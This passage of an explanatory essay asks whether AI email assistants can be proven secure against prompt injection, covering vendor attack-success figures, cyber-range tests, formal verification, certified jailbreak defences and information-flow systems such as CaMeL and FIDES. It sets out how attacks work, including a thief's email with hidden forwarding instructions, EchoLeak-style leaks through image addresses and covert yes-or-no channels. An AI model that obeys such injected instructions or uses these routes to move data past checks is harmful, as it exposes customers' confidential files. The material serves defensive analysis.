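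Anthropic treats the stronger attacker as a stress test, not as a forecast, because the attacker had optimised its attacks on the same 40 scenarios and could make many attempts. The high rates also arose because Fable 5.1's safety classifier passes a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when it detects a possible cyberattack. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach.

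By the zero-failure formula, that puts Fable 5.1's own failure rate below about 0.11% for requests of that kind. But the classifier did not divide the requests at random, so the more aggressive attacks may have gone to the older model. A safeguard against one kind of misuse had also made the system easier to attack in another way, and an auditor's certificate for "Fable 5.1" would have covered a system in which Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests.

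In the browser test, which had the best result, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded with the defences on. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.27% at 95% confidence. But the testers made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and repeating attempts in one scenario provides less information than trying different scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the bound is that an attacker with ten attempts would succeed in at most 2.7% of similar scenarios. The testers had also developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 before using them on newer models, so the result gives no bound for an attack designed to defeat Fable 5.1 and its defences.

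A good result in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reported in February that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment never succeeded, even with 200 attempts. When the model used a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In September's tests of Fable 5.1, coding was the weak point and screen use was almost secure. The model, the tests and the attackers had all changed, so nobody can tell from these figures how much each contributed to the difference.

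OpenAI's results show that the failure rate depends on the type of attack. In August, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of its newest models, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. The model failed on an average of 3.77% of indirect attacks, which hide instructions in emails, web pages or files. TechRepublic notes that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. The email assistant's auditor would need the indirect figure. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in about 18 independent attempts.

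These measurements are useful because they can show an auditor that one model is far easier to attack than another, that a defence helps in coding tasks but not when a model operates a computer screen, or that a firm has chosen a model with a 94% attack success rate to read its customers' mail. But premise 2 claims only that none of them shows that an attacker will fail, and that remains true.

### Attackers improve after the audit

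Even a thorough test covers only the attacks available when it is run. OpenAI reports that on an older model, GPT-5.1, its automated attacker GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers did so in 13%. A company that had used human testers to certify a product built on GPT-5.1 would have missed most of the scenarios that an automated attacker could break. Its test results would have become much less informative once such an attacker existed, even if the product had not changed.

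A benchmark can also become harder when its makers update it. In the original results for Claude Opus 5, an attacker with 15 attempts at Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time. Anthropic's September card reported a rate of 4.8% for the same model. By then, Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios. The tests had also begun to include answers from the older fallback models, so the newer attacks may explain only part of the increase. A firm that had quoted 2.0% in a contract would have had to explain why the figure had more than doubled.

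The clearest recent case involves attacks on a conventional computer network, not prompt injection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

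On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at AISI's hardened cyber range. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had only the goal of gaining control of the systems in the research part of the network. It formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them and built its own tools. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

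AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding to the attack. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a setup error also gave the model more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it had no login credentials. The result shows that an expert judgement about what attackers could do had become wrong within the year, but under these conditions it does not show that the model could break into any well-defended company. It also suggests that persistence and skill are becoming much easier for attackers to obtain. An AI agent may soon need only a night to refine an email that once took a skilled attacker a week.

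The NCSC responded by advising organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A SOC 2 report covering 2025 would rest on such an analysis. AISI had already estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, based on how long the tasks would take human experts. At that rate, task length would grow nearly sixfold over a 12-month audit period. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, newer models then exceeded the trend.

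The companies that provide these models offer some protection because they can block requests and monitor how customers use them, but this protection may not last. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI expects that open-weight models with comparable skills, which anyone can download and run without such monitoring, may appear in 2027.

Conventional software also faces better attackers, and Zero Energy consisted almost entirely of conventional software. Testing cannot rule out an unknown flaw in either conventional software or a model, but the two differ in what happens after someone finds one. A programmer who replaces a careless database command with a parameterised query closes that route for good, even to more skilled attackers. Training a model to resist a particular attack usually only makes the attack less likely to work. In OpenAI's figures,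 for example, an attack that feeds the model fake reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, a great improvement that still leaves the route open.

A security measurement can account for the attacker by estimating how much it costs to find a successful attack. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by an AI security nonprofit, does this for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. FAR.AI looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in some field. Finding one for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost about $58. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it put the cost above $14,200.

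A similar figure for prompt injection would be useful to an auditor, who could compare it with what the customer files are worth to a thief. It would also reflect that an attacker has to find a reusable attack only once. But the cost depends on the search method, and FAR.AI used a basic set of publicly documented techniques. A better method could lower the cost at any time, so the auditor would have to ask for a new figure regularly, just as with a failure rate.

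### The comparison with deceived employees

Rejecting an AI assistant that an attacker can fool once in a thousand attempts may seem unfair, especially if the clerk it replaces was easier to fool. People fall for fraudulent emails too, and both the GDPR and the audit standards allow for this. No regulator asks a bank to prove that its staff can never be deceived.

The usual reply is that employees differ from each other, while every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends one malicious email to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarises it. Suppose that each of 1,000 employees independently has a 5% chance of being deceived by an email. About 50 will be deceived, and almost always between 30 and 70. Now suppose that 1,000 copies of a model share all their weaknesses, and that the email has a 5% chance of working on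 the model. The expected number of failures is still 50, but either all the copies will fail or none will.

A company can prepare for 50 employees making a mistake, and those who were suspicious may warn the rest. It is much harder to prepare for 1,000 copies of a model all making a mistake in the same minute. A regulator has even more reason to worry, because the copies may belong to 1,000 different companies that each passed their own audit. The attacker can also practise on a copy of the model until the attack succeeds more than 5% of the time, which isn't possible with a human target such as a finance director.

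An email that successfully attacks a model at one company may fail at another, because copies of the model run with different instructions, tools, files and settings. In Cisco's tests, turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of conversational attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%. In Anthropic's browser test without extra defences, all 29 successful attempts fell in ten of the 110 scenarios. Shared weaknesses are also easier to fix, because a vendor that finds one can repair every copy at once, whereas training 1,000 employees takes months and some of them will forget.

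Employees are sometimes deceived too, so it is unreasonable to demand that a model never be. But the comparison does not justify relying on a low failure rate alone, because companies do not rely on their employees' judgement alone. They restrict which files each person can open, require a second signature on large payments and investigate when something looks wrong. Few companies would let a clerk who opens letters from strangers send out any customer's file without approval, however well the clerk had done in training.

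## Proofs about the model itself

Unlike a clerk's judgement, a neural network can be the subject of a proof, because it is a mathematical function that anyone with its parameters can write down in full. A proof that the function never produces a certain output would hold however many attempts an attacker made. Researchers have been proving such things about small networks for about a decade. Premise 3 of the argument, that proof can give evidence covering every case, depends partly on whether anyone can do the same for a language model that reads email.

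### How a solver checks a network

To verify a network formally, an engineer specifies a range of inputs and a property that the output must have for every input in that range. A program called a solver then searches for a counterexample, an input in the range whose output lacks the property. The solver finds one, shows that there is none, or runs out of time.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its prototype uses 45 small networks, each with about 300 neurons. Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and chooses between "clear of conflict" and various turns. One property to prove is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. An engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges for the five numbers,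 which gives the solver an exact property to check.

A much smaller network shows how the solver works. Let its output be *y* = *r*(*x*) − *r*(*x* − 1), where *r*(*z*) equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Neurons that apply this function are called ReLUs. Suppose *x* lies between 0 and 2, and the property to prove is that *y* never exceeds 1. Bounding each term separately shows only that *y* is at most 2, because the first term can reach 2 and the second can be 0. The solver therefore splits the range at 1, where the second neuron switches on. Up to that point, *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. Beyond it, *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. Neither half contains a counterexample, so the property holds for every *x* in the range, including values a tester would never try.

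At worst, each neuron doubles the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that splits a neuron into cases only when necessary, and used it on ACAS Xu networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could analyse. The paper also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method always finds one, or rules one out, quickly. The result concerns the hardest cases, and solvers have since handled much larger networks.

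An annual competition in neural network verification gives an idea of the current scale. In 2025, eight teams worked on 25 sets of tasks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table gives the sizes of some networks in the 2026 tasks, which are not necessarily sizes that any tool managed to verify.

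| Network | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

Language models are also transformers, but the ones that companies use typically have billions of parameters, while the vision transformers in the table have at most 76,000.

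### What such a proof covers

The input range for ACAS Xu can cover a whole class of encounters, but for image networks it is usually one photograph with every pixel allowed to vary slightly. The factory with the vial inspector could prove, for each test photograph, that no such variation changes the verdict, but it would have no proof about the next vial's photograph. If the proof succeeded for all 299 photographs in a random sample, the factory would have statistical evidence, at 95% confidence, that it would succeed for at least 99% of similar photographs.

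The proof also depends on the solver. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and one set of tasks exists to catch faulty solvers. An auditor can check a claimed counterexample by running the network once. To accept that no counterexample exists, the auditor has to trust the solver or have a proof that a simpler program can check. The runner-up in 2026 was vibecheck, a solver its developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. Good solvers are evidently becoming easier to write, but an auditor would still need a reason to trust each one.

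Rounding can also be a problem, because many solvers assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers when they run a network. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the boundary of a property can become valid or invalid depending on how the computer does the arithmetic. A proof about the exact function may therefore not hold when the network runs on a particular chip, unless the solver allows for rounding, as some do.

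### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee, but it works on much larger networks because it needs only their outputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) applied it to classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Earlier methods could not certify models of that size, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022).

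Suppose the factory wants a certificate for the verdict on one photograph.

1. Software makes many copies of the photograph and adds random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. The model classifies every copy, and the system returns the most common verdict.
3. From the counts, the software calculates a lower bound *p* on the probability that the model gives this verdict for a noisy copy, at a chosen confidence such as 99.9%. If *p* is not above one half, the system gives no verdict.
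4. The software calculates the certified radius:

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96. No change to the photograph smaller than *R* can alter the system's verdict. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

The formula works because a small change to the photograph moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. If an attacker changes the photograph by a distance *r*, the probability of the original verdict can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ). This bound stays above one half as long as *r* is less than *R*.

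Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the model classifies the vial as cracked in all of 1,000 noisy copies. At 99.9% confidence, *p* is about 0.993 and *R* about 0.62. Using 100,000 copies would raise *R* only to about 0.95. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values. A change of 0.62 spread evenly across them would shift each value by less than half a step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file. The certificate would not cover an attacker who stuck a label on the vial.

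The proof also depends on a statistical estimate. The formula is a theorem, but *p* comes from a sample, and at 99.9% confidence there is up to a 0.1% chance that the sample made *p* too high. This is still much better evidence against an attacker than a failure rate measured on test emails, because the factory draws the noise itself from a distribution it knows, so the attacker cannot make the sample unrepresentative. The Miller–Rabin test for primes has the same advantage.

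More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the model less accurate. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) explains that the certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that changes the verdict. A small radius therefore doesn't show that an attack exists.

### Certificates for language models

Words can't be altered by tiny amounts the way the brightness of a pixel can, so certified defences for language models change or remove pieces of text. The two described here are designed to stop jailbreaks.

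SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the results. If each altered copy has an independent 80% chance of making the jailbreak fail, the chance that it fails in at least half of ten copies is about 99.4%. In SmoothLLM's certificate, the per-copy probability rests on the assumption, set out in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), that the attacker's added text stops working whenever at least *k* of its characters change.

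*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this assumption rarely holds in practice. In its experiments, the success rate of known attacks fell gradually as more characters changed, and did not drop to zero. The paper proposes assuming only that an attack fails with at least a certain probability once *k* characters have changed. This is more realistic, but the probability comes from measurements of known attacks, so the new certificate has the same weakness as a test on a fixed list of attacks. The EchoLeak email was worded as an ordinary request, which a model can usually still follow despite a few typing errors.

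*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not assume attacks are fragile. The method makes many copies of the prompt, keeping the fixed part and randomly removing pieces of the rest, then combines the model's answers to them. If the attacker has changed only a few tokens, many of the copies will contain none of the changed tokens.

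The standard calculation for this kind of defence shows how far such a guarantee can reach. Suppose a text has *n* tokens, the attacker has replaced *r* of them, and each copy keeps *k* tokens at random. The chance that a copy contains none of the attacker's tokens is

C(*n* − *r*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tokens from *n*. The replacements can change the model's answer only on the other copies. For the majority to be safe whatever the attacker writes, the share of copies with safe answers must exceed one half by more than the share that the attacker can affect. With 200 tokens, of which each copy keeps 50, this is possible for at most two replaced tokens. If each copy keeps only ten tokens, the limit rises to 13, but the model then has to judge a text from a twentieth of its words. Cheng and colleagues therefore train the model to cope with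 the gaps.

On Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the method cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% is an ordinary test result. The certificate covers only variants that differ from the original prompt in a limited number of tokens.

That limit makes sense for a jailbreak, where the attacker might start from a request that the model refuses and add a few words. It is much less useful for the email assistant, because a stranger who sends a malicious email has written all of it. There is no safe original that differs from it by only 2 or 13 tokens.

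### The missing specification

A faster solver would not fill this gap, because the company would still have to specify what to prove. It wants to prove that the assistant does not follow malicious instructions, but nobody has an exact definition of that property in terms of text. "Please send the latest account statement to this address" is a normal request if it comes from the client's accountant and an attack if it comes from a thief. The emails could be identical, so no rule based only on the words can distinguish them.

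The company could choose a property that is easier to define. It might require the assistant to ignore every instruction in an email, but then the assistant could not act on a customer's request for a refund. It might forbid any reply that contains a sentence from a customer file, but the model could still leak the same facts in different words. It could also define "malicious" as whatever a second model labels malicious. A solver could in principle work with that definition, but the proof would cover only the second model's labels, including the wrong ones.

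Verification researchers already do something similar for images. One task in the 2026 competition concerns networks that generate pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead. "Shows a vehicle ten metres away" has no simple definition in pixels, so the researchers joined the generator to a second network that assesses the picture. A solver can then prove a property of the second network's output, but the proof does not show that the second network assesses the picture correctly.

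The competition's sentence classifier has a related problem. It receives each sentence as 30 numbers, and an engineer can verify the classifier over a defined range around those numbers. But that range may leave out a sentence with the same meaning or include one with a different meaning.

### The case for quantitative guarantees

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accept that specifications are hard to write but argue that safety-critical AI needs them. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months. Someone could also build a backdoor into a model that would be cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the backdoor's trigger. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous systems to carry the same burden of evidence as those who build aircraft or nuclear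 plants.

Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including any uncertainty about those effects. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and provides evidence that others can audit. For an AI that controls an electricity grid, the world model might describe how power flows respond to each command, and the specification might set a maximum probability of a blackout.

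Under this definition, a guarantee can be a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes more reliable with more computing, so the definition requires less than the word "guaranteed" suggests. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts. This approach would fit a legal duty to provide "appropriate" security quite well, because a regulator could compare the bound with a stated limit.

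### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They proved that bugs would not make the software fail, but proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

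Dickson says the most worrying AI threats are also hard to model. To predict exactly what a new virus would do, scientists would have to simulate years of activity in a human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Misinformation is no easier to model, because a true photograph can mislead people in the wrong context. Dickson expects AI to help find proofs but doubts it will supply the missing models and data in time.

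Nora Ammann, who helped write the 2024 paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can leave out a great deal and still be sound. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. To show that a virus cannot infect people, scientists might only need to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would err on the side of safety by also rejecting some useful gene therapies. Ammann adds that software can compare the world model with what happens and switch to a more cautious controller if they differ.

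This is a good answer for systems that scientists understand well, such as grids and supply chains. It does not help with the email assistant. Ammann herself writes that the approach is not promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety "seems intractable".

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is the other main critique, replied to Ammann that the agenda was "vaporware" and that a working demonstration would be more convincing than papers. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, agreed that verifying transformers directly was unlikely to be practical. He favours a "gatekeeper", a simple program that lets a model's output take effect only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. For a machine that makes DNA, the gatekeeper could check each order against a list of permitted sequences.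 A biosafety board would decide what belongs on the list, so nobody would have to define "harmful" mathematically.

One of Dickson's objections applies even when the mathematics is perfect. Someone who receives a proof about an online chatbot cannot tell whether the proof covers the chatbot they are connected to. Auditors have the same difficulty with any rented model. Even when a company runs the model itself, auditors have to check that the company is using the files the proof covers.

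### What the Safeguarded AI programme has produced

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into testing these ideas. Dalrymple first directed its Safeguarded AI programme, and Ammann has since taken over. The programme began in mid-2024, and its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA funded 22 projects on the underlying theory. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would develop quantitative guarantees for particular applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

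ARIA changed the plan that November. In its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had set aside £18 million to develop AI that could use the programme's tools, but he now thought commercial models would soon be able to do much of this. ARIA moved the money to the tools, which are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write software together with machine-checked proofs. It later cancelled the second round of industrial applications in favour of cybersecurity.

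The results published so far are mostly foundational. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing and testing AI tools with companies, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA does not appear to have published a guarantee about how a large language model will behave. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. These projects range from protecting code on Android devices to containing AI agents. An engineer can prove that an agent cannot escape its container without proving anything else about how the agent will behave.

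If proofs became easier to produce, people would still have to check what had been proved. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. She also lists Dickson's last objection among the open problems. Before accepting a vendor's proof, a regulator needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system the vendor is selling.

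## Proofs about the software around the model

A company can also try to prove that the software around its language model will stop an attacker from doing certain things, even when the attacker controls what the model writes. Such a proof can be useful without proving anything about the model itself. The NCSC's advice to limit a model's privileges also assumes that an attacker will sometimes control the model's output.

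For the email assistant, the surrounding software is the code that opens customer files and sends messages. Engineers can write an exact specification for that code, such as "no text from a customer's file goes to anyone not on that customer's contact list". The rule refers only to files, messages and lists, which a program can track, so engineers don't have to define what counts as a malicious instruction. In this approach, called information-flow control, ordinary software enforces rules on where data from each source may go. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s and have recently applied it to AI agents.

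### CaMeL on the email assistant

Several of these systems build on CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and proposes an extension.

Suppose an employee types, "Send Acme's account statement to the address in this morning's email from its accountant." But a thief sent that email, which gives the thief's address and contains a hidden instruction to forward all the company's files. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps.

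1. One model, the planner, reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the address, fetch the statement, send the statement to the address. The planner never reads the email, so the hidden instruction cannot add a step.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan. It gives the email to a second model, the reader, which has no tools. The reader may obey the hidden instruction, but it can only return a piece of text, which the interpreter stores as "address".
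3. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it. The statement came from Acme's file, and only the company's staff and Acme's listed contacts may read it. The address came from an outside email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function written in the programming language Python. The policy checks whether the recipient is one of the people who may read the statement. The thief is not, so the interpreter refuses to send it.

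Willison proposed the design that separates the planner from the reader in 2023. It defeats the hidden instruction, but that would not have been enough here. The employee had asked for the statement to be sent to whatever address the email contained, so the thief did not need a hidden instruction. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker can do harm this way, by corrupting the data used in a correct plan, and they added the records and policies to prevent it.

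The result does not depend on either model resisting the attack, so sending a thousand versions of the email would work no better than sending one. CaMeL would also have blocked the request if the real accountant had moved to a new address. The software cannot distinguish a genuine change of address from a theft, so an employee has to decide.

### Labels and policies in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which works similarly but lets the planner adapt as it goes. Every piece of data has one label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and another that lists the people who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another,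 only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two. Anything a model writes is treated as a combination of everything in its input, because the software cannot determine which parts the model used.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Under the first, the assistant may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced that action. Under the second, it may send data only to people who are allowed to read that data. The second policy does not stop prompt injection by itself, since an attacker might still get the assistant to send a strange message to a colleague, but it keeps the customer's file away from outsiders.

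CaMeL's planner has to write its whole plan before any email arrives, while FIDES's planner chooses one step at a time. It normally receives only a name for an untrusted email, such as "email 1", which it can pass to other tools without reading the text. If it reads the text, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks payments and other consequential actions.

The planner can also send the reader a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A "yes" leaves no room for hidden instructions, so the company might let the assistant act on it. But the attacker still influences the answer, and 20 yes-or-no answers could select any of about a million outcomes. A cautious company would limit how many such answers can affect one action.

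### Tasks completed and approvals needed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. The table gives the results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The task figures are for tests without an attack.

| Assistant | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
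|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The unprotected assistant completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four environments, and the fully protected FIDES completed 50%. Adding only policy checks to the unprotected assistant reduced its average to 42%, so hiding untrusted text from the planner recovered some of the loss. Hiding text without policy checks was not secure, because the planner could still read a hidden email and follow the instructions in it.

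The zeros depend partly on the researchers' choices. They marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so none could arrive through a trusted field. A company would have to work out for itself which fields an attacker can write to. AgentDojo's automatic scoring also counted three successful attacks on the fully protected FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and ruled them out. Across all the tests, the cases they ruled out included attempts that the policy had blocked, but also messages that the policy allowed and text changes that did not affect the assistant's actions, some of which a company might still object to.

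The policy was meant to block many of the lost tasks. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks require the assistant to decide what to do from data it finds while working. For example, a user may ask it to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once the planner reads the file, FIDES blocks any payment. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the names that stood for hidden text. OpenAI's o1 made fewer such mistakes, and with it FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Current models would probably complete more, but they could not complete the tasks that the policy forbids.

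Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss from defences such as CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30% on AgentDojo, somewhat less than the GPT-4o averages imply. They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because, in practice, an unprotected assistant often has to ask its user before every consequential action, and the benchmark does not count those interruptions. With information-flow control, the assistant needs to ask only when it cannot show that an action complies with the policy. By their count, even a basic version cut approvals by up to a third without reducing the number of tasks completed.

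Their own assistant, PRUDENTIA, takes the policies into account when it plans. When nobody was available to approve anything, it completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten steps, but a user who misses a hidden instruction in the email has vouched for that too. PRUDENTIA has no equivalent for releasing confidential data, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

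The extra computing is manageable for office work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls and that a task involving ten emails can take more than ten seconds. In internal tests, reusing plans known to be safe and reading structured data with ordinary code instead of a model cut the time and the amount of text processed by up to half.

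Planning is harder when an assistant operates a computer through its screen, because the planner has to allow in advance for any window that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. If an assistant remembers earlier requests, a malicious instruction saved during one request could take effect during a later one. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by keeping the labels attached to stored data from one request to the next.

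### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues prove that their design can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two possible versions of the company's data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, and call them *alike* if they differ only in things that an outsider is not allowed to see. Let *g* be the combined effect of one particular series of actions by the assistant. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every series of actions the assistant can take,

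if *d*₁ and *d*₂ are alike, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) are alike.

If the assistant copied a customer's balance into an email to an outsider, two versions of the data with different balances would lead to different emails, which the property rules out. The proof treats the model as a deterministic function whose input includes any random seed, but does not assume that the model makes good decisions.

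The property does not cover what an outsider can learn from the assistant's *choice* of actions. Suppose the assistant writes to a debt collector only when a customer's payment is overdue. The collector could infer from even a blank email that the customer owes money. A stronger property, non-interference, would cover such leaks, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because an assistant that had read anything confidential could hardly contact outsiders. The proof also does not cover the timing of messages or the size of network traffic.

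The assistant can also mislead its user without breaking any rule. Suppose an employee asks it to summarise three emails and send the summary to a manager, and one email contains an instruction to leave out a customer's complaint. If the assistant obeys, the summary goes to the right person and discloses nothing confidential, but it omits the complaint. The company could forbid the assistant to send any text derived from untrusted data, but that would stop it from sending summaries of outside mail.

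The guarantee also depends on the policy and the labels being correct. If Acme's contact list still includes an accountant Acme dismissed last year, the interpreter will send that accountant the statement, because the policy allows it. An employee who has approved 20 harmless messages that the software had blocked may also undo the protection by approving the thief's message without reading it.

Identifying every route by which data can leave is harder. In the EchoLeak attack, data left through the web address of an image in Copilot's reply. Costa and colleagues set up FIDES to check policies before the assistant uses a tool and to treat replies to the user as harmless, so an attack like EchoLeak would bypass those checks. FIDES can check replies too, but only if an engineer realises that a reply can carry data out of the company.

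The code that enforces a policy may contain a bug even if the policy is correct and covers every route. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, the original CaMeL paper lists its lack of formality as a limitation, and researchers have begun to address it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines security for such agents in a form that a computer can check. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks each plan before the interpreter runs it. It converts the plan into a finite set of states with possible steps between them, and a program called a model checker examines every path.

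Checking whole paths allows rules about the order of events. A rule for a security team's assistant might forbid it to disconnect a computer from the network until a person approves, or require it to close every incident ticket it opens. CaMeL checks one action at a time, so it cannot naturally express the ticket rule. If a plan fails, the model checker returns a path that breaks the rule, and the planner can try to repair the plan. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may run any number of times, which keeps the set of states finite but makes it reject some safe plans.

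CaMeLoT's result is a proof about the plan. It assumes that the interpreter runs the plan correctly and labels the data properly. To remove those assumptions, the company would need a proof about the interpreter's own code.

### Proofs that auditors and certifiers have accepted

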